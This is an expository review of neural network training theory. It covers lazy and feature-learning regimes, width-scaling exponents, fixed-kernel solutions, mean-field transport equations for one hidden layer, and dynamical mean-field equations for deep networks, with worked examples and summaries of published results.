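Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment of this kind, in which a student with 200 ReLU neurons learns from a teacher with three. The inputs are two-dimensional, and the student's output is multiplied by α/N, so α is 1/γ₀. They compare two students that differ only in α. With α = 0.1 (γ₀ = 10), the student's incoming weights grow considerably and gather around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. With α = 30 (γ₀ ≈ 0.03), they hardly move, although the loss still falls. At this width, a plain factor of 1/√N would correspond to α ≈ 14, which is much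 closer to the lazy example (α = 30) than to the rich one (α = 0.1).

At a fixed width, changing γ₀ moves the network gradually from one regime to the other. Huang and Deng call this a crossover and say that whether there is a sharp transition depends on the model. However, there is a sharp boundary between the powers of N that lead to one regime and those that lead to the other.

### All the powers of the width

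Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classify these powers for networks of any depth. Each layer l has a multiplier N^(−a_l) and trainable weights whose starting standard deviation is N^(−b_l), and the learning rate is proportional to N^(−c). From all these exponents they calculate a single one, r, such that training moves the last hidden layer by an amount of order N^(−r). For one hidden layer it is

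r = 2a₁ + c + min(a₂ + b₂, 2a₂ + c).

Each term in the formula comes from a factor in one update. The learning rate contributes c. The first layer's multiplier contributes 2a₁ because it enters twice, once in the gradient and once when the changed weight acts on the input. The last term comes from the size of the outgoing weight, which also multiplies the gradient. Its exponent is a₂ + b₂ for the weight's starting size and 2a₂ + c for the size acquired in training, and the formula uses the exponent for whichever size is larger.

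Some combinations of exponents are useless because a negative r makes the hidden activations blow up as the network widens, and other combinations make the output blow up or never change. Yang and Hu prove that every remaining combination falls into one of two classes, a result they call the "Dynamical Dichotomy". If r = 0, the hidden features change in the wide limit. If r > 0, the features do not change, and gradient descent reduces to training with a fixed kernel.

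| Scheme | Outgoing weight, with its multiplier | Starting output | Movement of the last hidden layer | Wide limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a learning rate of order 1/N | 1/√N | order 1 | 1/√N | fixed features |
| Tangent-kernel | 1/√N | order 1 | 1/√N | fixed features |
| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | 1/N | 1/√N | order 1 | moving features |
| Maximal update | 1/N | 1/√N | order 1 | moving features |

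The first row describes the default starting weights in the PyTorch software library. With a learning rate that shrinks more slowly than 1/N, such a network becomes unstable as it widens, and with a rate of 1/N its hidden features stay fixed during training. This result applies to the infinite-width limit, and Yang and Hu stress that it does not contradict the feature learning people observe in networks of finite width. The last row is their proposal, which lets every layer change as much as it can without becoming unstable.

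The theorem's proof covers tanh and a smooth approximation to ReLU, and assumes that the number of training steps does not grow with the width. The theorem fails for a linear network with one hidden layer if only the incoming weights are trainable, because the features then move although the kernel is fixed. It also implies that any stable scheme with moving features starts from a function that vanishes in the wide limit. The converse is false, because when γ grows like the fourth root of N, the starting function vanishes in that limit but the features do not move.

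Under this classification, the starting variance alone cannot determine the regime, because raising a_l by θ and lowering b_l by θ in every layer, while lowering c by 2θ, leaves the function unchanged at every step of training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) accordingly describes the regime as depending on how the starting scale, learning rate and width relate to each other.

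### A phase diagram for ReLU networks

*Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (Luo and colleagues, 2020) shows that two exponents, p and q, are enough to describe how the starting scales affect a ReLU network with one hidden layer under gradient flow. The remaining choices only rescale time. The typical size of one neuron's contribution to the starting output is N^(−p), and the ratio of the outgoing to the incoming starting weights is N^(−q). The paper classifies networks by the relative change of the incoming weights during training, which can go to zero, stay finite or go to infinity in the wide limit.

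A scaling argument gives the boundary. If the contributions of N neurons at their starting size all had the same sign, they would add up to an output of order N^(1−p). When p < 1, this is far larger than the labels, so small relative changes in the weights are enough to fit them, and training is lazy. When p > 1, the contributions have to grow by a factor of N^(p−1). If the outgoing weights start out no smaller than the incoming ones (q ≤ 0), the incoming weights have to grow too. But if the outgoing weights start out much smaller (q > 0), they change fastest in relative terms, and they can supply the growth alone until they have grown by a factor of N^q and caught up with the incoming weights. The boundary is therefore p = 1 for q ≤ 0 and p = 1 + q for q > 0.

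On the lazy side of this line, the network behaves like a model with fixed random features. On the other side, which Luo and colleagues call the condensed regime, the incoming weights lose their starting directions, and in experiments the active neurons gathered along a few discrete directions. Yang and Hu's classification excludes this regime because it covers only networks whose pre-activations start at order one and stay bounded.

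Common choices of starting scale can lead to different wide limits. Unit variances with a factor of 1/√N give p = 1/2 and q = 0, which is lazy, while a factor of 1/N gives p = 1 and q = 0, which is on the boundary. The ReLU rule from *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* and the Xavier rule also have different limits, at least for one hidden layer, although people use them almost interchangeably. The ReLU rule sets each variance to 2 divided by the number of incoming connections, so p and q are both 1/2, which is again lazy. The Xavier rule divides by the number of incoming plus outgoing connections. With a fixed number of inputs and outputs, both layers then have variances of order 1/N, and the network is on the boundary.

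The same quantities appear in calculations that do not take powers of N. In the solvable model of *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026), for example, training is lazy when γ₀ is far below a threshold that rises with the starting variances of both layers.

### Solving the fixed-feature case

When K stays constant, the equation for the output is linear, and for squared loss one can solve it exactly. Let X stand for the list of training inputs, y for their labels, K for the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and K(x, X) for the row of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs. On the training inputs, the error y − f(X) obeys

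d(y − f(X))/dt = −K (y − f(X)), so y − f_t(X) = e^(−Kt) (y − f₀(X)).

Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, the error decays as e^(−λt), so the network learns some patterns in the labels much sooner than others. Inserting this error into the equation for a new input and integrating over time gives the formula of Lee and colleagues,

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) (y − f₀(X)).

The formula applies whenever K is invertible. It contains no weights, so one can predict the outcome of training at any time from the kernel and the starting function alone.

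With one training point x₁ the matrices become numbers:

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + [K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁)] (1 − e^(−K(x₁, x₁)t)) (y₁ − f₀(x₁)).

For the ReLU network above with γ = 1 and inputs of length one, the Gaussian averages give K = (sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ)/(2π) in the wide limit, where θ is the angle between two inputs. K is 1 for identical inputs and 0.47 for inputs 60 degrees apart. In an example with label y₁ = 2, one random draw of the weights gives f₀(x₁) = 0.5 and f₀(x) = 0.7, where x is 60 degrees from x₁. The error at x₁ starts at 1.5 and decays as e^(−t), so less than 1 per cent remains at t = 5. The output at x rises by 0.47 × 1.5 and ends at 1.41. With 10,000 neurons, the pre-activation of a typical active neuron at x₁ moves by only about 0.015.

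A second draw might give f₀(x₁) = −0.4 and f₀(x) = −0.6. After training, the output at x is then −0.6 + 0.47 × 2.4 = 0.53. Both networks fit the training point perfectly and have the same kernel, yet their outputs at x differ by almost 0.9.

### What the starting weights contribute

At the end of training the solution splits into two parts:

f(x) = K(x, X) K⁻¹ y + [f₀(x) − K(x, X) K⁻¹ f₀(X)].

The first part depends on the labels and the kernel K. In the wide limit it is the same for every draw of the starting weights, and their distribution affects it only through K. K can be computed from the architecture and the variances of the layers, using recursions like those for an untrained network. The shape of the weight distribution usually doesn't matter.

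Multiplying K by a constant speeds up training but cancels out of K(x, X)K⁻¹, so for the ReLU network the variances of the two layers affect the first part only through their ratio. In the example above, the influence of x₁ on x is 0.47 for equal variances. It approaches 0.61 if the incoming weights are much larger than the outgoing ones, and 0.33 if they are much smaller.

The second part, in square brackets, is the remainder that differs from seed to seed. It is the starting function minus the network's best reconstruction of that function from its values at the training points. In the example, the remainder is 0.46 for the first draw and −0.41 for the second. Over all draws, its standard deviation at x is 0.57, compared with 0.71 for the starting function, so training on one point 60 degrees away removes only a fifth of the random spread.

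Of the two parts, only the remainder depends on the overall scale of the weights. Multiplying both variances by four makes the starting function and the remainder four times as large. A network in the lazy regime can therefore perform worse with larger starting weights, even though its kernel's predictions stay the same.

In *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) prove that the starting function f₀ systematically adds to the error. If f₀ averages to zero over random draws of the starting weights, the expected squared error on new inputs is the error of a network that starts from the zero function, plus the same method's expected squared error in reconstructing f₀ from its values at the training inputs. The second term cannot be negative. They also show that part of f₀ survives because lazy training finds the weights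 nearest to the start among all those that fit the data, so it moves the function away from f₀ only where fitting the data requires it. The endpoint is the same for a wide class of regression losses, but the result does not extend to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, whose minimum lies at infinitely large weights.

Lee and colleagues find that a wide network's predictions over many seeds follow a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and covariance that one can calculate at any training time. The spread of the predictions is the network's uncertainty in the Bayesian sense if one trains only the outgoing weights, but in general the distribution is not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

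### Removing the remainder

The simplest remedy is to subtract the starting function and train f(x) − f₀(x) instead of f(x). This leaves the gradients, and hence the kernel, unchanged, and the output starts at exactly zero. The drawback is that one must store the starting weights and evaluate the starting network along with the trained one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest combining two copies of the original network with the same starting weights. The output is the difference between the copies divided by √2, which is exactly zero at the start. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so K is unchanged, and their weights diverge once training begins. In their experiments, this antisymmetric start sped up training and improved generalisation, including in networks outside the lazy regime, where the theorem does not apply. Chizat and colleagues use a similar method for one hidden layer,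 duplicating every neuron and reversing the sign of the copy's outgoing weight.

Averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks also reduces the remainder, but slowly, since it takes 100 networks to cut the standard deviation by a factor of ten. Starting the outgoing weights at zero takes less computation, but it removes the incoming weights' contribution to the kernel and so also changes the first part of the solution.

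*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) treats the starting function as a useful way to control which of the many possible solutions training reaches. A reasonable guess at the target is a better starting function than zero.

### Do real networks train like this?

The main objection to the lazy regime as a model of deep learning is that kernel methods can need more data than networks whose features move. Suppose the inputs have 100 components and the label is a cubic function of a single hidden combination of them, v·x. With Gaussian starting weights, the kernel treats all directions of the input space alike, so it doesn't favour functions of v·x over other cubic functions, and there are 171,700 different cubic products of 100 variables. A network that can turn its neurons towards v has a much smaller problem to solve. Simon and colleagues review proofs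 that networks with moving features need fewer examples than kernel methods on targets of this type, and they say that fixed-kernel theory often overestimates how much data a network needs.

Experiments support this. Chizat and colleagues trained student networks with 50 neurons on 1,000 examples from a three-neuron teacher with 100 inputs. As the starting variance increased, the test error rose until it reached that of the linearised model. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) trained networks on a continuous version of XOR (the rule "one or the other but not both") and held out part of the input region, where only the rich networks gave correct answers.

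Fixed hidden features probably reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, an image-recognition task, but by less than the 28 percentage points that Chizat and colleagues' main comparison suggests. Their widened VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, classified 89.7 per cent of the test images correctly with ordinary training and 61.7 per cent when a very large output multiplier made it lazy. But the lazy version got only 61.0 per cent of its training images right, so it had failed to fit the data in the time available, and much of the gap may come from slow optimisation instead of poor features. Chizat and colleagues also cite 77.4 per cent for a linearised network with a specially designed architecture, and 84.2 per cent for a different method with random fixed features.

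Yang and Hu prove that in the lazy limit, where hidden features stay fixed, pretraining a network and then fitting a new output layer to its features is no better than using random features. They confirmed this on Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. In the lazy limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while a feature-learning network separated the two groups. The infinitely wide feature-learning network also did better on word analogies than the lazy one or any of the finite networks.

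Defenders of the lazy approximation can reply that some tasks do not need new features. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), two-layer networks with five different output scales, spanning a factor of 16, learned to classify points from Gaussian clouds. Their hidden representations differed in the expected order, but their test accuracy was nearly identical throughout training.

Fine-tuning, which trains an already trained network a little further on a new task, may be a more important example. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models remain close to the linear approximation during fine-tuning. This is compatible with Yang and Hu's result, because the starting weights are no longer random. Pretraining has already shaped the features that determine the kernel, and f₀ is a useful function worth keeping. However, *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*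 (2026) finds that, for some tasks, regimes between lazy and rich generalise better than either.

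## One hidden layer with moving features: the density of neurons

When the hidden features of a nonlinear network move, the equations close only if we track the whole distribution of the neurons' weights. In the spring of 2018, four groups derived the equation that this distribution obeys for one hidden layer with a factor of 1/N in front of the sum: Mei and colleagues; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; Sirignano and Spiliopoulos; and Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*.

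### The transport equation

As in the gas picture of the first section, each neuron is a point θ = (a, w). When N is very large the points form a cloud with density ρ(a, w), and the average that gives the network's output becomes an integral:

f(x) = ∫ a φ(w·x) ρ(a, w) da dw.

The gradient-flow equations of the first section give the velocity of each neuron. Both of them are slopes of one function,

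Ψ(a, w) = −⟨(y − f(x)) a φ(w·x)⟩,

with da/dt = −∂Ψ/∂a and dw/dt = −∂Ψ/∂w. Ψ therefore acts as a potential energy, and each neuron slides downhill on it, towards weights whose output matches the remaining error. Inserting the integral for f splits Ψ into two parts:

Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(θ′) dθ′,

where V(θ) = −⟨y aφ(w·x)⟩ and U(θ, θ′) = ⟨aφ(w·x) a′φ(w′·x)⟩. V draws a neuron towards weights that reproduce the labels. U is an interaction between pairs. Two neurons with similar outputs repel each other, because whatever one of them has already explained is no longer part of the error that drives the other.

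The last step is bookkeeping. Suppose for a moment that a neuron has a single weight θ and moves with velocity v(θ). The share of neurons between θ and θ + δ can change only if neurons cross the two ends of this interval. They enter at the rate ρ(θ)v(θ) and leave at the rate ρ(θ + δ)v(θ + δ). Dividing the difference by δ and letting δ shrink gives ∂ρ/∂t = −∂(ρv)/∂θ. With many weights the same argument, with v = −∇Ψ, gives the transport equation

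∂ρ_t/∂t = ∇·(ρ_t ∇Ψ(θ; ρ_t)).

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to all of a neuron's weights, and ∇· adds up the net flow over all directions. The equation does not contain N, and it is closed because Ψ depends only on the data and ρ_t.

The loss is a convex function of the density, because mixing two densities mixes their outputs, and the squared error of a mixture is never more than the mixture of the squared errors. Convexity does not guarantee that training finds the best density, however, because, as Mei and colleagues point out, neurons cannot jump. If the neurons form two separate clusters, the share in each stays the same while the clusters remain apart. Training is steepest descent under this restriction, with the distance between two densities measured by how far the neurons must travel to turn one into the other. (Mathematicians call this the Wasserstein distance, and the descent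 a Wasserstein gradient flow.) Training can stop at any density for which Ψ is flat at every occupied point. The best density must meet a much stronger requirement, that every occupied point is a lowest point of Ψ.

### Neurons that respond to a field they create together

*Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) clearly sets out the coupling argument usually used to connect the smooth density to a real network of N neurons. The real network starts from N independent draws. N imaginary neurons start from the same draws, but they respond to the field of the infinitely wide network and not to each other. The imaginary neurons therefore stay exactly independent, and at any time t they are a random sample from ρ_t.

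Each real neuron starts at the same point as its imaginary twin. The field acting on it is an average over N neurons, so it differs from the ideal field by order 1/√N. The two therefore drift apart slowly, at least at first. If N is large enough, any small group of real neurons stays close to a group of independent ones, even after training has changed all of them.

This is called propagation of chaos. "Chaos" here means independence. Training preserves the independence of the starting weights, even though the neurons still interact through f(x).

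Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan (2026), in *Mean field sequence*, tested this picture with a self-consistency experiment. They trained a wide network on a function of two inputs, with a piecewise-linear version of tanh as the activation. Each neuron has two incoming weights, so it can be plotted as a point in the plane, and the trained neurons formed a clover-leaf pattern. Vaintrob and Greenspan then froze this network and trained 2,048 new neurons from random starts, each one separately, on the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. The new neurons formed the same clover-leaf pattern, and a network built from them had a very similar loss.

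The result did not hold when Vaintrob and Greenspan used the field of a different network, one closer to the fixed-feature regime. The independently trained neurons did not match that network's density.

This is a visual comparison on one small task. The new neurons also responded to the field of the finished network, whereas in the transport equation they would respond to the field as it changes from the start of training. The experiment varied the field but not the starting distribution, so it doesn't show how much the clover leaf depends on that distribution.

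### What remains of the starting law

In the wide limit the field is deterministic, so a neuron's starting weights fix its whole path. Let Θ_t(θ₀) be the point that a neuron starting at θ₀ has reached at time t. The density ρ_t is then the starting density carried along by this flow, and the learned function is an average over the starting law:

f_t(x) = ∫ A_t φ(W_t·x) ρ₀(θ₀) dθ₀, where (A_t, W_t) = Θ_t(θ₀).

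The distribution of the starting weights determines where the neurons begin and helps create the field that moves them. There is no general reason for either effect to depend only on the variance.

In the extreme case, the starting law puts all the neurons at one point. The same force acts on each of them, so they never separate, and the network always computes aφ(w·x), however many neurons it has. If they start at five points, the network never does better than five neurons could. ReLU neurons whose weights all start at zero never move.

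A less extreme example shows two laws with equal variances leading to different functions. A ReLU network with two inputs is trained on a single example, x₁ = (1, 0) with label 1. Each incoming weight starts at +1 or −1 with equal chance. Under law A, the outgoing weight does too. Under law B, the outgoing weight starts at zero for 99 per cent of the neurons, and at +10 or −10 with equal chance for the rest. The outgoing weight has mean 0 and variance 1 under both laws. In the wide limit, both networks start as the zero function and have the same starting tangent kernel. If the kernel stayed fixed, both trained networks would output 0.25 at the new input x₂ = (0, 1). With moving features, the output is 0.20 under law A and 0.23 under law B.

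To see why, let u be a neuron's first incoming weight and let s be the error at x₁ accumulated over training time. Neurons with positive u obey da/ds = u and du/ds = a. Under law A, all of these neurons stay active. Under law B, u falls to zero almost at once in the neurons that start with a = −10, and ReLU then makes them inactive on the training example. The weights of the other neurons have to change more to fit the label, which raises the average outgoing weight and therefore the output at x₂.

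Still, part of the starting law does not affect what a ReLU network learns. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU neuron by λ multiplies its velocity by λ and its output by λ², so the neuron follows the same path, scaled by λ. The learned function therefore depends on ρ₀ only through the total squared size of the neurons that point in each direction of the space of (a, w). For example, a Gaussian law with equal variances for all weights is equivalent to a uniform law on a sphere with the same mean squared radius. In *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026) use this kind of reduction to describe the training of a wide ReLU network as the motion of a distribution of mass on a sphere. Laws A and B give different distributions on that sphere because their neurons have different ratios of outgoing to incoming weights.

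### From forty weights to one length

A density over 40 weights is much too large to compute on a grid, but symmetry can reduce its dimension. Mei and colleagues' main example is a classification problem whose two classes have the same centre. Inputs with label +1 come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 + Δ in every direction, and inputs with label −1 come from one with standard deviation 1 − Δ. No straight boundary separates the classes, and the only property of an input that helps classify it is its length.

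The distribution of the data is unchanged by any rotation. If the starting distribution of the weights is also rotation-symmetric, then ρ_t remains so at all later times. Since the outgoing weights are all fixed at 1 here, we only need to follow the density of the length r = ‖w‖, and the transport equation reduces to an equation in one variable. This simplification exists only for the density, because no finite set of neurons is unchanged by every rotation.

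Mei and colleagues trained a network with 40 inputs and 800 neurons at Δ = 0.8. The activation was flat at −2.5 for pre-activations below 0.5, flat at 7.5 above 1.5, and linear in between. Each weight started from a Gaussian with variance 0.8²/40. Histograms of the 800 lengths closely matched the solution of the reduced equation after a thousand, 4 million and 10 million training steps. The calculation assumed infinitely many inputs and neurons, so the match is better than one might expect.

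In this problem the shape of the starting law matters little because each neuron has many inputs, regardless of the network's width. The squared length of w is a sum of 40 independent squares, one per input, so the lengths start close to 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. With more inputs they are closer still. When Δ was 0.2, the lengths stayed close together throughout training, and an equation for a single length starting at 0.8 predicted the loss well. When Δ was 0.8, the lengths spread out during training, so predicting the loss required the density.

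Less symmetric problems need more variables. If the two classes differ in only some input directions, each neuron needs two lengths, one within those directions and one outside them. With ReLU and trained outgoing weights and biases, each neuron needs four variables. Mei and colleagues also solved this case, for 320 inputs of which 60 were relevant. The solution reproduced long flat stretches in the loss and agreed well with an 800-neuron network for about the first million steps.

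For the single-length problem they also proved that training comes close to the lowest possible loss, provided the activation is monotone, the number of inputs is large and N exceeds some multiple of that number. The number of examples needed is proportional to the number of inputs and does not depend on N. The theorem requires a starting law that gives r a bounded density and, in the limit of many inputs, gives the starting network a lower loss than one that always outputs zero.

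### A start from which training fails

Mei and colleagues then built an example where the starting variance determines whether the network learns anything. They replaced the activation with one that equals −2.5 up to zero, falls to −4 at 0.5, rises to 7.5 at 1.5 and stays there. The network had 320 inputs and 800 neurons, Δ was 0.5, and each weight started with variance κ²/320. With κ = 0.4, the network reached a small loss. With κ = 0.1, its weights shrank almost to zero and it misclassified half of the inputs, no better than guessing. They ran each case once, and the equation for the density of r predicted both outcomes.

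The difference comes from how many pre-activations get past the bottom of the activation's dip, at 0.5. When the weights are tiny, every neuron outputs about −2.5 for both classes. The labels +1 and −1 are both higher than that, so gradient descent raises the output for every input. Just above zero the activation slopes downwards, so smaller weights raise the output. Beyond 0.5, larger weights raise it steeply. For the class with the larger spread, the pre-activations have a standard deviation of 0.15 when κ = 0.1, so hardly any of them exceed 0.5. When κ = 0.4 the standard deviation is 0.6, and about a fifth of them do.

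Mei and colleagues constructed this example deliberately. They have a general test for whether a cloud concentrated at one point is stable, and they chose the activation so that the point w = 0 would pass it. A cloud that starts close enough to a stable point collapses onto it exponentially fast. The example gives little indication of how often ordinary networks fail in this way, but it shows that an infinitely wide network can get stuck and that the reduced equation can predict when.

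### When training finds the best density

Chizat and Bach proved that wide networks avoid such traps under two main conditions. The condition on the architecture is that scaling a neuron's weights must scale its output in a simple way, as it does for ReLU with trained outgoing weights. The dipping network violates this condition because its outgoing weights are fixed and its activation doesn't scale this way.

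The other condition is on the support of the starting distribution, the set of points around which it places neurons. For ReLU-type activations, the support must be bounded and must separate a small sphere around the origin from a larger one, so that every continuous path between the two spheres meets the support. A uniform distribution on a sphere has this property. For sigmoid activations, it is enough that all outgoing weights start at zero while the incoming weights cover their whole space. If these conditions and some technical ones hold, and if the density converges, its limit has the lowest possible loss.

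The argument for ReLU is roughly as follows. Suppose the cloud is about to settle at a density that is not the best. Then Ψ is negative in some direction, and a neuron pointing that way would grow and lower the loss. The cloud could therefore settle there only if no neuron pointed that way. But the flow can stretch the cloud but not tear it, so a cloud that surrounds the origin at the start keeps surrounding it, and some neurons lie in every direction.

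This condition does not depend on the variance. A Gaussian cut off at some large radius satisfies it, but coin-flip weights do not, because they occupy only the corners of a cube. Coin-flip networks may still succeed, since the condition is sufficient and may be far from necessary. No finite network satisfies it either, yet in small experiments by Chizat and Bach, in which a teacher with four ReLU neurons supplied the labels, students with 10 and 100 neurons succeeded and only the one with 5 failed. On several other synthetic problems, networks succeeded with slightly more neurons than the simplest solution needs.

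The theorem gives no useful convergence rate. It guarantees that some neurons point in a helpful direction, but they may be a tiny fraction of the total, and it does not bound how long they take to grow large enough to matter. Chizat and Bach call their results non-quantitative, and they could not rule out a density that never converges. Because the slope of ReLU jumps at zero, their ReLU result covers a rewritten network in which the outgoing signs are fixed and the incoming weights enter through their signed squares.

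Eight years later the picture is somewhat better. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues proved that wide ReLU networks do converge when they start near a solution, and that the distance shrinks at least as fast as an explicit power of time. Before that, even convergence without a rate was an open question. Their result is local, so it does not say how long a network takes to get near a solution from a random start. (Adding noise to the training gives convergence from almost any start, but it also changes the solution, as a later section explains.)

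### How wide the network has to be

A finite network differs from the density in what it can represent and in the path it follows during training. Mei and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the best network with N neurons has a loss within order 1/N of the best density's loss. The difference between the training paths is harder to analyze.

The 2018 bound on this second gap needed many more neurons than there are weights per neuron. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, removed that requirement. If the outgoing weights are fixed, then up to training time T the difference in loss is at most about

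K e^(KT) / √N,

apart from a logarithmic factor and an error from the size of the training steps. The constant K depends on how smooth and how large the activation, the data and the starting weights are, but not directly on the number of inputs. For some problems K may grow with the number of inputs anyway, though for the two-Gaussian problem above it does not. The step size still has to be much smaller than one over the number of weights per neuron. If the outgoing weights are trained too, e^(KT) becomes e^(KT³). Both bounds assume a bounded activation, which excludes ReLU.

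The exponentials come from the coupling argument, because in the worst case the gap between a neuron and its imaginary twin grows at a rate proportional to its size. With K = 1 and T = 3, the width needed to cancel the exponential is e⁶, or about 400, if the outgoing weights are fixed, and e⁵⁴, or about 3 × 10²³, if they are trained. Real networks match the density at far smaller widths, so the second bound is clearly very loose. But Mei and colleagues did not expect to avoid exponential growth in general, since their assumptions allow unstable training, in which small differences between networks really do grow.

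Glasgow and Bruna avoid the exponential growth in time by assuming that the loss falls fast enough. The field that pulls twins apart comes from the remaining error, so it weakens as the network fits the data. If L_t is the loss of the infinitely wide network in excess of the lowest possible loss, the total stretching is at most a factor of exp(C ∫ √L_t dt), for some constant C. This stays finite for all time if L_t falls faster than 1/t². In that case, if L_t falls like t^(−c), the squared difference between the outputs of the finite and infinite networks is bounded at all times by a power of the number of inputs times N^(−c/6). Once c reaches 6, the bound shrinks at the ideal rate of 1/N. For c = 3, a fourfold increase in width halves the bound.

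The result requires a smooth activation and starting weights within a bounded region, but no noise and no assumption about the shape of the loss near its minimum. The main theorem also keeps the outgoing weights fixed. Whether the loss falls fast enough depends on the problem, and one usually cannot check this in advance. In Glasgow and Bruna's simulations of synthetic problems, the loss often fell fast enough when the distribution of neurons that solves the problem was smooth. Their bound covers only the output, so individual neurons may keep drifting away from their twins indefinitely, in directions that hardly change the function.

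## Deep networks with moving features: equations for averaged kernels

With one hidden layer, each neuron is a point whose coordinates are its own weights, and the density of these points describes the whole network. This no longer works with several hidden layers, because the weight Wᵢⱼ from neuron j in one hidden layer to neuron i in the next belongs to both neurons. A neuron in the second layer also has N incoming weights, where N is the width, so the number of coordinates needed to describe it grows with N. Nguyen and Pham (2021), in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*, point out that the symmetries of neighbouring layers also depend on each other, because renumbering the neurons of a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged only if one reorders the weights on both sides of the layer to match.

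A histogram of the weights between two wide layers would also show little of what the network learned, because training barely changes it. In the maximal-update scaling of Yang and Hu, each of these weights changes by only about γ₀/√N of its starting size, which is around 1 per cent with 10,000 neurons and γ₀ = 1. The network still learns because the changes to a neuron's N incoming weights line up with the activity of the layer below, and together they shift the neuron's pre-activation by a finite amount.

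Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore leave the weights out of the description and follow averages over the neurons of each layer.

### Two kernels for each layer

Their network has L hidden layers of width N:

h¹ = W⁰x, h^(ℓ+1) = (1/√N) W^ℓ φ(h^ℓ), f(x) = (1/(γ₀N)) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(hᵢ^L).

Here h^ℓ is the list of pre-activations in layer ℓ, the aᵢ are the readout weights, which leave the last hidden layer, and γ₀ is the richness parameter from the section on output scale. All weights start as independent Gaussians with variance one.

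The feature kernel of a layer is

Φ(x,t; x′,s) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(hᵢ(x,t)) φ(hᵢ(x′,s)).

It measures how similar the layer's response to input x at training time t is to its response to input x′ at time s.

The gradient kernel does the same for the signals that travel backwards. Let gᵢ = γ₀N ∂f/∂hᵢ, which says how strongly the output responds to the pre-activation of neuron i. By the chain rule gᵢ = φ′(hᵢ) zᵢ, where zᵢ = (1/√N) Σₖ Wₖᵢ gₖ is the feedback that neuron i receives from the layer above. In the last hidden layer, zᵢ is simply aᵢ. The gradient kernel is then

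G(x,t; x′,s) = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ(x,t) gᵢ(x′,s).

In the wide limit both kernels are self-averaging. They also determine the output, because the tangent kernel is a sum of their products at equal times,

K(x,x′) = Σ G^(ℓ+1)(x,t; x′,t) Φ^ℓ(x,t; x′,t), with ℓ running from 0 to L,

where Φ⁰ = x·x′ and G^(L+1) = 1. For L = 1 this is the two-term kernel of the first section. As before, the output changes at the rate Σₘ K(x,xₘ) eₘ, where eₘ is the error on training example m.

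### The equations for a typical neuron

To close the equations, one needs to know how the kernels themselves change. Splitting the weights into their starting values and all the updates so far gives, for a neuron above the first layer,

h(x,t) = χ(x,t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σₘ eₘ(s) Φ(x,t; xₘ,s) g(xₘ,s) ds,

where Φ belongs to the layer below. The integral is a memory term. At time s, example m changed the neuron's incoming weights in proportion to the error eₘ(s), the feedback g(xₘ,s) and the activity of the layer below. That old change affects the response to x at time t to the extent that the activity below now resembles the activity then, and Φ(x,t; xₘ,s) is exactly this resemblance. This is why the theory needs kernels that compare two different times.

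The remaining term, χ, is the starting weight matrix applied to the current activity of the layer below. If that activity were independent of the matrix, χ would be Gaussian with covariance Φ. But the activity comes to depend on the matrix during training, because backpropagation sends the feedback used for training the layer below through the same weights.

This effect travels in a loop between adjacent layers. Neuron i sends feedback gᵢ to neuron j in the layer below, which receives Wᵢⱼgᵢ/√N. Training then changes the activity of neuron j by γ₀A times what it received, where A is a response function still to be calculated. This change travels back up through the same weight and adds γ₀A gᵢ Wᵢⱼ²/N to the pre-activation of neuron i. Each contribution is tiny, but Wᵢⱼ² is never negative, so the contributions from the N neurons in the lower layer do not cancel. Their sum is γ₀A gᵢ, because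 the average squared weight is 1.

With this echo included, and a similar one for the feedback, the equations for a typical neuron are

h(x,t) = u(x,t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σₘ [A(x,t; xₘ,s) + eₘ(s) Φ(x,t; xₘ,s)] g(xₘ,s) ds,

z(x,t) = r(x,t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σₘ [B(x,t; xₘ,s) + eₘ(s) G(x,t; xₘ,s)] φ(h(xₘ,s)) ds,

with g = φ′(h) z. In the first equation A and Φ describe the layer below, and in the second B and G describe the layer above.

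| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u | Random input from below through the starting weights; Gaussian, with the covariance Φ of the layer below |
| r | Random feedback from above through the starting weights; Gaussian, with the covariance G of the layer above |
| Terms with eₘ | Effect of all earlier updates to the weights on that side of the neuron |
| A | Average change in φ(h(x,t)) in the layer below per unit of extra feedback r(xₘ,s), divided by γ₀ |
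| B | Average change in g(x,t) in the layer above per unit of extra input u(xₘ,s), divided by γ₀ |

The first hidden layer has no A, because the inputs do not depend on feedback, and the last has no B. To close the system, each layer's kernels must equal the averages of φ(h)φ(h) and g·g over neurons that obey these equations. Physicists call this approach dynamical mean-field theory.

With one hidden layer, u stays fixed at the neuron's starting pre-activations and r at its starting readout weight. The equations then amount to the previous section's transport equation, written in terms of pre-activations instead of weights. When γ₀ = 0, the integrals vanish and h and z stay Gaussian, as in the fixed-feature regime.

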